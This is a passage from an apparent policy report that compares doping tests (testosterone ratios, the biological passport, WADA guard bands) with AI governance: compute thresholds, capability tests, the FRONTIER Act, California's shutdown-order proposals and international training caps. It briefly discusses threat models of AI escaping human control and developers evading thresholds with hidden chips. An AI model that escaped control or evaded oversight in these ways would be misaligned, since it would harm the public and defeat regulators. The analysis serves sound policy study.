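Testers have also used a fixed line to detect doping with testosterone, which builds muscle and speeds recovery. The body makes both testosterone and epitestosterone, a related substance with little effect on muscle. Injecting testosterone raises the first but not the second, which increases the ratio between them in urine. The ratio is more useful than the amount of testosterone because drinking a lot of water dilutes both substances equally and leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio is around 1 in many men, and laboratories have treated a ratio above 4 as suspicious.

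However, the test result depends on how the body gets rid of testosterone. The gene UGT2B17 codes for an enzyme that attaches a sugar-like molecule to testosterone, which helps it pass into the urine. Men without a working copy of the gene excrete much less testosterone in this form, although they may have as much in their blood as anyone else. Schulze and colleagues (2008) found that these men can receive testosterone and stay below the fixed line.

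Invented figures show how this can happen:

| | Before the injection | After the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Man with the gene | 40 / 40 = 1 | 240 / 40 = 6 |
| Man without the gene | 4 / 40 = 0.1 | 24 / 40 = 0.6 |

Testosterone in the urine rises sixfold in both men, but only the man with the gene goes above the limit of 4. The other man would need a fortyfold rise to reach it. If the limit were lowered to 0.5 for everyone, he would fail the test, but so would most men who had not doped. But a tester who knew that his usual ratio was 0.1 would find 0.6 very suspicious.

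### Comparing athletes with themselves

The athlete biological passport, introduced in 2009, is based on this idea. It records an athlete's test results over time, at first only blood measurements, and flags changes that doping would explain better than normal variation or a stay at altitude. *Athlete biological passport* explains that the earlier population limits could not allow for such differences, and that dopers could adjust their doses to stay below them.

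The statistics start from what is normal for the population and give more weight to the athlete's own results as they accumulate. Suppose that clean male riders have an average haematocrit of 45%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between riders, and that each rider's readings vary around his own average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Before a rider's first test, the range that should contain 99% of clean readings is

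45 ± 2.58 × √(3² + 1.5²), or about 36.4% to 53.6%.

If his first five readings average 42%, the best estimate of his personal average is 42.1%, with a remaining uncertainty of about 0.65 points. The range for his sixth reading is then

42.1 ± 2.58 × √(0.65² + 1.5²), or about 37.9% to 46.4%.

A sixth reading of 49% would pass the UCI's old rule but fall well outside this range. The real passport applies the same principle using several blood markers and a more complex model.

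A personal range also produces false alarms. If 1,000 clean riders each take ten tests, a 99% range will flag about 100 of the 10,000 readings. So a flag can justify investigating an athlete, but it can't prove guilt by itself. In this report's terms, the passport is a trigger with a different threshold for each athlete.

Riders told an independent commission on doping in cycling that the passport had made doping much harder, according to Canadian Cycling Magazine. But riders could still take very small doses of EPO, and volunteers have taken it for 10 to 12 weeks without the passport flagging any of them as suspicious. Cyclingnews' *CIRC recommends retroactive testing, survey of doping* reports that riders could look up their own blood profiles and might use them to dope just below the level that would be flagged. The commission recommended delaying athletes' access to their results.

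Verbruggen points out two other limitations of the passport. A rider who is already taking EPO when testers first measure him will appear to have a high natural level. Testers also need a series of tests to establish a rider's personal range, so they can't use the passport on the morning of a race to decide whether a new rider may start.

### Limits on what laboratories report

Some numbers in WADA's rules mostly account for uncertainty in testing, though they look like permitted doses. *The regulation of threshold levels for prohibited substances in the world anti-doping program* (Duffy, Henderson and O'Brien, 2023) explains that any amount of a prohibited substance normally counts as a violation, and that WADA makes two main kinds of exception.

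For a few substances, eight in the 2022 rules, WADA sets a threshold and adds a margin for measurement error:

decision limit = threshold + guard band.

If the threshold is 100 units and the guard band is 15, the laboratory reports a sample only above 115, where it can be at least 95% confident that the true amount exceeds 100. A sample that measures 110 is probably above the threshold too, but the laboratory gives the athlete the benefit of the doubt and does not report it.

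WADA sets a minimum reporting level for more than 30 other substances, mainly to protect athletes who swallowed a trace by accident. Ordinary medicines sometimes contain traces of diuretics, which dopers use to hide other drugs. Ideally, the level is above what a contaminated pill would produce and below what would hide another drug. An athlete who deliberately takes too little to reach the level still breaks the rules, but the laboratory won't report it. Duffy and colleagues warn that these limits may protect some athletes who dope in small doses.

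The distinction has exceptions. WADA's thresholds for some asthma medicines permit limited use, because athletes with asthma need treatment. But a clean laboratory report generally doesn't mean that the athlete took a safe dose or took nothing.

### The Enhanced Games

On 24 May 2026, a private company held the first Enhanced Games in Las Vegas, which allowed athletes to use performance-enhancing drugs such as testosterone and human growth hormone (Khan, Cox and colleagues, *Foreword*, 2026). Stanford Law School's *Analyzing Doping, Enhanced Sport, and Enterprise Responsibility*, written before the event, lists planned prizes of $250,000 per win and bonuses of up to $1 million. The founder, Aron D'Souza, promised the "safest sporting event in history", with medical checks before and during competition. WADA called the event dangerous and irresponsible.

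Demas reports that only one performance across about 22 events beat an official record. Three winners, including the men's and women's 100-metre champions, competed without drugs to remain eligible for the Olympics. The drugs other athletes had taken were often undisclosed. Demas opposes the Games, and *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* criticises both the reasoning and the references in an earlier commentary of his, so his interpretation warrants some caution.

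The results show that drugs don't guarantee victory, but drugs may still make a difference. Nobody randomly assigned athletes to take drugs, and the fastest sprinters may have had the strongest reasons to protect their Olympic careers. A fair test would compare similar athletes with and without drugs, or the same athletes before and after taking them.

A single competition can show even less about safety. If 40 athletes took drugs and none became seriously ill, the true rate of serious illness could still be as high as 7%, by the same calculation as for a model that fails all its test runs. Damage to the heart or liver may also take years to appear, and outsiders can't link later illnesses to particular drugs if they don't know who took which.

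Savulescu and Foddy propose a public limit on each athlete's physical condition, which anyone could compare with the test results. The Games did not test this proposal either, because the public had to trust the organisers' medical supervision. The Stanford essay suggests that organisers should pay for independent testing, monitoring and compensation if they encourage athletes to take such risks. This would give organisers a financial reason to supervise athletes well, but it would not determine which dose is safe.

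### Comparing the lessons with AI

In the testosterone example, the same injection produced a ratio of 6 in one man and 0.6 in another. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on puzzle games when the same weights ran in a different harness. In both cases, people who look only at the dose or the weights, or at one test result, may misjudge the effect.

A sports doctor can study how a drug affects the range of people likely to take it, and those people don't choose the genes that affect their response. Users of an AI model can choose its tools, budget and safeguards, and an evaluator has to consider users who are looking for the most dangerous deployment. The average response is therefore a much poorer guide for AI models than for drugs.

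Riders who doped up to a haematocrit of 50% resemble a developer who plans a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations to stay below a threshold of 10^26. Whether this is a problem depends on whether the line is meant as a safe limit or as a trigger for inspection. If 50% were a safe haematocrit in every race, a rider who deliberately reached 49% would be in no danger from thick blood. But his test result would no longer help testers find dopers, because it would look like a clean rider's. Gaming can thus make a line useless as a trigger even when it would be acceptable as a safe limit. Similarly, a developer who stays just below a compute threshold avoids the inspection that might have found a dangerous ability.

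A limit on one quantity also lets people increase others. A rider with a hematocrit of 49% could add steroids, and a developer who trains a model with just under 10^26 operations can still improve it through distillation, better data or more inference compute. For sport, Savulescu and Foddy propose testing many aspects of an athlete's health. This is easier than testing an AI model, because doctors know the body's vital organs well, while a model may acquire abilities nobody thought to test.

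The passport is a useful comparison for ongoing monitoring of a hosted model. A company might notice that an account used for months to write advertising copy was suddenly being used to scan computer networks. Both activities might be legal and fall below any fixed limit on usage, but the change would justify a closer look. Attackers, like dopers, could adapt. They could open a new account with no history or change their behaviour gradually.

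It would be harder to compare a new model with earlier ones in the same way. A large change in an adult's blood values is suspicious because they normally stay within a fairly narrow range, but developers expect each new model to be better than the last, so a large change in its scores is often intended. A passport for AI would therefore work better for tracking how people use one model, or for retesting it when someone adds a tool, than for judging a new generation.

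WADA's guard band suggests a further comparison, but the margin has to go in the opposite direction. WADA adds it to the threshold because a false accusation can end a career. If the aim is to keep a dangerous model from slipping through, the margin should come off:

limit for action = danger level − margin for error.

If testers think that a score of 80 means serious danger and their tests may understate a model's ability by 15 points, the company should act at 65. Anthropic followed the same logic when it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards because it could not rule out the danger. WADA can tolerate missing some dopers more easily than a safety regulator can tolerate missing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

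### Where the comparison fails

Sport and AI differ most in who bears the risk. An athlete who takes EPO mainly endangers himself. Savulescu and Foddy's argument relies heavily on this, because they think an informed adult should be free to accept a risk to his own body. Rivals may come under pressure to take the drug too, but they can refuse and leave the sport. A hospital that loses its patient records in an AI-assisted cyberattack never agreed to the risk. The argument from consent therefore does not entitle an AI company to impose that risk on other people, even if its customers accept it.

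A mistake could also do more harm with AI. If the UCI let a rider start with dangerously thick blood, it endangered mainly that rider, whereas a company that wrongly classifies an AI model as harmless makes the same mistake about every copy. Nobody can withdraw published copies the way the UCI could keep a rider out of a race.

An athlete's body also changes within limits that a model doesn't have. A rider can inject EPO or saline after a test, but he can't fundamentally change his body within hours. A user can give a model new tools within minutes, or fine-tune an open-weight model in a day or two.

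Sports authorities can deter cheating even when they detect it late, because athletes have reputations, careers and titles to lose and can be tested again the next month. Someone running a private copy of an open model may be anonymous, and nobody can require them to submit the model for another test.

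## Moving the line, adding other tests, or banning

Lawmakers can respond to the weaknesses of a fixed threshold by revising the number, combining it with other criteria, regulating how people use models, or prohibiting the largest training runs. Comparing these remedies fairly requires asking which failure each one fixes, what burdens it imposes, who could evade it, and whether it still works once a developer has published the weights.

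### Who may change the number

Revising a threshold addresses its most predictable failure, going out of date. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. (LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, is a legal research group whose staff were commenting on a draft of California's 2025 expert report.) They expect a law without updates to miss the models it was meant for, burden models that have turned out to be harmless, or both. They also warn that legislators will probably leave updating out unless pressed to include it. The final draft of SB 1047 adjusted only for inflation.

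The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself. California's legislature kept that power, but SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, according to the Governor of California (2025). The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require a new under secretary of commerce to review its threshold of 10^26 operations at least every two years. Any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

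The bill directs the under secretary to aim for a threshold that covers the models that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of gains in algorithmic efficiency. But the under secretary may only raise the threshold, and efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. If methods improve threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 6.4 × 10^24 in two and a half years, the length of one review period plus the notice. Lowering the threshold in response would require a new law. The restriction probably reassures small companies, because no agency could extend the law to them without a vote in Congress.

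Weil and colleagues discuss three objections to updating: companies can't plan if the rules keep changing, an agency might stretch the law to things the legislature never meant to regulate, and a state agency may not have the expertise to judge the evidence. They propose fixing the review dates, specifying what data the agency must consider, and writing the law's purpose into the definition so that an agency couldn't use a law on extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots.

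The agency also needs evidence about models below the threshold, because that evidence could show a reason to lower it. If the developers of these models don't have to report, the agency will have to test some of them itself.

Reviews also invite lobbying, because each one gives companies another chance to argue for a number that suits them, and the largest can afford to send experts every time. But legislators face lobbying too, as when California's Assembly raised SB 53's revenue limit fivefold to address opponents' concerns. If nobody can revise the number later, any concession lobbyists win stays in place.

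Legislators could reduce both lobbying and uncertainty by putting a formula in the law, much as tax laws adjust for inflation:

threshold after t years = original threshold / g^t,

where g is the assumed yearly gain in efficiency. Suppose they assume that g is 3 and it turns out to be 6. After three years the threshold is 8 times too high, because (6/3)^3 = 8. A fixed threshold would be 216 times too high. Even a poor estimate of g therefore does much better than none, if the aim is to keep marking the same ability. If the estimate is too high, however, the threshold will soon cover harmless models, so somebody still needs the power to correct it.

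Updating the threshold takes little effort, but it doesn't stop anyone from evading it with more inference compute or better tools. It also comes too late to control copies of weights that have already been published.

### Filters and second routes

A law that uses two criteria can produce fewer false alarms by covering only models that meet both, or miss fewer dangerous models by covering those that meet either one.

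Take the earlier example of 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The compute threshold caught 8 of the dangerous models and 12 harmless ones. Now add a quick capability test that catches 9 of the 10 dangerous models and 19 of the 190 harmless ones, and assume that the two criteria make their mistakes independently. The expected numbers are:

| Models the law covers | Dangerous models caught (of 10) | Harmless models caught (of 190) |
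|---|---|---|
| Above the compute threshold | 8 | 12 |
| Flagged by the capability test | 9 | 19 |
| Both | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Either | 9.8 | 29.8 |

Weil and colleagues recommend compute as a first filter, with capability tests as a complement. If the tests apply only to models that pass the filter, the law covers only models that meet both criteria. Testing then costs less, because testers examine 20 models instead of 200, and the law exempts nearly all the harmless ones. But testers never examine the 2 dangerous models that the filter missed. To cover them, a law needs a second route, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

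The second route is expensive if it means testing every model. A regulator could instead test only those that score well on public benchmarks or were trained on the outputs of a model above the threshold. The gain may also be smaller than in the table, because real mistakes are not independent. For example, a specialised biological model might be missed by both tests because it used little training compute and does badly on a general capability test.

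The number of users is another possible criterion. It makes sense for harms that grow with ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, but it is a poor measure of the risk of an attack that needs only one skilled user. Users of open-weight models are also hard to count, since nobody knows how many people run downloaded copies.

Weil and colleagues suggest other ways to make a law more precise without moving the threshold, such as giving small companies lighter duties or exempting a model that has not contributed to a given risk after months of use. Such an exemption is reasonable for a hosted model because the regulator can revoke it. With open weights, a few months in which the model has not contributed to the risk are weak evidence, since users may improve the model later and the exemption will already have influenced what the developer released. Weil and colleagues would let developers combine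 the paperwork for similar distilled models but may extend rules against specific dangers to each one.

### Regulating the company

A law can also select companies instead of models and then regulate everything a selected company does. This fixes several problems with model thresholds. A company couldn't escape its duties by releasing several models that each fall just below 10^26 operations, and the law would cover models it uses only internally. Some precautions, such as protecting weights from thieves or supervising thousands of agents, also concern the company's practices more than any one model.

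The difficulty is how to select the companies. Number of employees is a poor criterion, as the example of DeepSeek showed, and revenue measures sales. The FRONTIER Act adds spending on AI development, which includes training, security and evaluation. An earlier draft from June had used annual revenue of $500 million. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below it:

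| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report before releasing a model; report critical incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; annual outside audit; report risks, including from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

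Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that tying coverage to substantial investment avoids "one-size-fits-all mandates" on smaller innovators. The spending test also covers some companies that a revenue test misses. For example, a young company with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would be a large frontier developer under this bill but would not face California's heaviest duties.

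The bill still has two gaps. Its higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion without selling anything would stay in the lowest tier. Every tier also requires a model trained above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so a company that spent $20 billion but kept each training run at 9 × 10^25 would have no duties. If high AI spending alone were enough to place a company in a tier, both gaps would close, but the bill would also cover companies that spend heavily on harmless models.

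Weil and colleagues prefer thresholds that use compute and other measures over thresholds based on the developer. A small company can build a dangerous model, especially if the model learns from a larger one, but spending tests are designed to exempt small companies. Company-based rules best suit the few firms with the most advanced models, large budgets and many agents. They don't cover an individual who fine-tunes a published model at home.

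The FRONTIER Act counts releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish another report before or at release, even if it had already reported on the hosted version. This rule is sensible because publishing the weights widens the range of possible deployments.

### California's recommendations

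The third remedy deals with deployment directly. In September 2026, after several cyberattacks by AI agents, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to propose new safety rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that some of these rules, including a "kill switch", had been in the bill he vetoed two years earlier. The agencies responded in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

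SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and lets the state check their claims, an approach Ziosi and her co-authors call "trust but verify". Under the November recommendations, the state would set the baseline standards. According to the Governor of California, companies would also undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News reports that licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.

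Unlike a single test before release, continuous testing lets testers examine a model again when someone gives it better tools or more autonomy. It also reduces the company's control over its own results, although money can still influence an outside tester. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters. The recommendations suggest that state officials might assign auditors to companies, so that auditors wouldn't have to please a company to be rehired.

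The FRONTIER Act relies on licensing to keep verifiers honest. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Under the Act's unusual standard, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model may lawfully be more dangerous. The House of Representatives text sets no maximum risk, and the people who bear the risk may not get the benefits.

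California's recommendations would also widen incident reporting, which SB 53 generally requires only after a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would make loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt. That would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, if the model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Reporting can't prevent the first incident, but it can help other companies and regulators learn what to look for. It also takes relatively little effort, although a very low bar would overwhelm officials with trivial reports.

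The most forceful recommendation would let California order a company to shut down a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News reports that the order would take effect at once, though the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate. Companies would also have to demonstrate in advance that they could shut their models down, which matters because an order is useless if the company can't find every running copy.

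A federal order under the FRONTIER Act would have firmer time limits. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full written one, renewable only with new findings. The secretary would have to justify the order in an expedited hearing. These protections would matter to a company that lost millions of dollars to a mistaken shutdown. But Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. If the government can act only once a catastrophe is imminent, somebody has to notice the danger in the short time between its first signs and the harm.

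California may not be able to adopt all of this, because the FRONTIER Act would prohibit states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Saxena's summary of the bill in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) doesn't list shutdown orders among the subjects closed to the states, so states might keep that power. Saxena also reports that the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

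Deployment safeguards fix more of the problem than a better threshold could, because they apply to tools, copies and users. They also take more work, because someone has to keep monitoring. Almost all of them rely on a host to apply them, so they don't reach private copies of an open model.

### Proposals to prohibit large training runs

If nobody can control a dangerous model after it exists, the remaining option is to prevent anyone from making it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and ask whether anyone could enforce them. Four of the proposals cap training compute: those by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. Two of these also cap computing speed, in operations per second.

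| Proposal | Prohibited training | Prohibited speed | Licensing or monitoring begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^24 FLOP; above 10^23 for post-training | No cap | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above 10^25 FLOP | No cap | Not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^19 per second | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 per second |
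| Aguirre | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^20 per second | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 per second |

A speed cap of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed, and a cap of 10^19 to about 10,000. Unlike a training cap, these caps limit a facility whatever it is doing. They would therefore prevent a company from running an enormous number of agents in one place, although it could still spread them across several facilities.

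Advocates of a ban fear that developers will create superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, before anyone knows how to control it. If such a system escaped control, there might be no chance to correct the mistake, so testing the finished model would come too late. Present tests also can't reliably rule out a dangerous ability. A cap avoids these problems because a company can check a planned training run against it before starting. An enforced cap would also remove the competitive reason for continuing, because it would stop rivals too. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause because its rivals might not do the same.

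The proposed caps differ by a factor of 1,000, partly because they leave different safety margins for improvements in training methods. If methods improve threefold a year, then after 6.3 years a developer with 10^24 FLOP could match what 10^27 FLOP achieves today. At a sixfold yearly gain, it would take 3.9 years. A cap of 10^27 would therefore have to fall quickly to keep blocking the same capabilities, while a cap of 10^24 already accounts for several years of progress. The lower cap also forbids much more. DeepSeek's R1 is built on a model trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a cap of 10^24 would make it illegal to repeat a training run that a Chinese company had completed by early 2025.

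Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a cap has to fall as algorithms improve. An agreement could slow that improvement by restricting research into more efficient methods, as Scher and colleagues propose. But such research needs far fewer chips than a large training run, and a good idea can fit on a few pages. Enforcing the restriction would mean supervising what scientists study and publish, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question of how much research bans could help to later work.

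### Why a ban needs something to measure

A simpler law might prohibit the creation of superintelligence, but a developer couldn't know whether a training run was illegal until it had finished, and perhaps not even then. Experts would disagree about whether the model was superintelligent, and a company could always claim it had aimed for something slightly weaker. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

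A ban on superintelligence has to prohibit something that comes earlier and that an inspector can measure, such as training compute, computing speed or the number of chips connected in one facility. Homicide law can define the crime by its outcome because everyone can recognise a death and the courts can still punish the killer afterwards. A ban on superintelligence defined in the same way could not rely on these conditions, because people might dispute the model's abilities or the model might already have escaped control.

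The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked this way. It capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and inspectors could measure enrichment without proving that Iran intended to build a bomb. But the relation between enrichment and bombs is fixed by physics, whereas the compute needed for a given ability falls every year. An AI ban should therefore state the danger in a purpose clause, as Weil and colleagues recommend for ordinary thresholds, and let a technical body revise the measurable limits to serve that purpose.

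California's proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. "Without human input" is hard to define, because a company could have one employee approve each step without reading it. Developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The state could base a cap on that measurable amount, though companies would dispute which work counts as AI development.

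### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping known facilities within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden chips. They think the first two are technically feasible. Inspectors can watch a known facility and, in the worst case, cut its power. New chips are traceable because very few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most advanced lithography machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors.

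Hidden chips are the weak point. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest also have known owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million may be unaccounted for. Satellite images reliably reveal facilities above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100 chips) by their large cooling equipment. In one test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it.

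The next table combines these findings with the time each hidden facility would need to reach the three caps if its chips ran at 40% of full speed.

| H100 chips | How visible the facility is | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days | 7.9 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling looks like a hotel's or hospital's | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
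| 10,000 | Satellites usually find it unless someone conceals it | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 290 days |

A cap of 10^27 FLOP is fairly easy to enforce today, because a cheater would need to hide about 100,000 chips for most of a year. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is much harder to enforce, since a facility that looks like part of a hospital could exceed it in a month. This is why Scher and colleagues want to monitor groups of as few as 16 chips. At the same speed per chip, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

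The strictest cap thus leaves the most room for algorithms to improve, but it is also the easiest to break in secret. A looser cap runs into the same problem later, because it has to fall as methods improve. Distributed training makes secret violations easier still, since a developer can combine several small hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics chips, which millions of people own, and the political question of how the United States and China would check each other. Their distinction between visible and hidden facilities rests largely on one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities.

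Published weights weaken any cap set below the compute used for existing models. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 would forbid training another model like it while thousands of people keep their copies. Fine-tuning would also continue, since the $29 example used 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, about 2,400 times less than even the post-training limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A cap can still prevent stronger open models in the future.

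### What a cap would cost and who would control it

A cap prohibits useful training along with dangerous training. A model above it might have helped chemists find a drug or found flaws in hospital software before attackers did. Some of these benefits would only be delayed if governments eventually lifted the cap, but patients who died in the meantime would never receive them. Supporters can reply that even a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe outweighs years of delay. Whether it does depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is, which nobody can measure well. It also depends on how much people can still achieve below the cap with better tools and more inference. The more they can achieve, the fewer benefits the cap blocks, but it also prevents less of the danger.

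Enforcing a ban would also concentrate power. Whoever controlled the monitored facilities could switch off much of the world's AI computing, and whoever granted exceptions could decide which country or company got the strongest models. Governments would be tempted to exempt their own armies and intelligence agencies. The FRONTIER Act, though not a ban, already excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A treaty with a similar exception would stop private companies while allowing states to build the most dangerous systems in secret.

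Companies that had trained large models before the cap would keep an advantage that newcomers could no longer match. An agreement could require them to retire those models, but the companies would resist, and weights already published couldn't be recalled. Doing nothing also concentrates power, because only a few unelected companies can pay for the largest training runs. An international body with inspectors from rival countries would be harder for one government to misuse. But it would also be slower to lower the cap, since each member with a large AI industry would have a reason to object.
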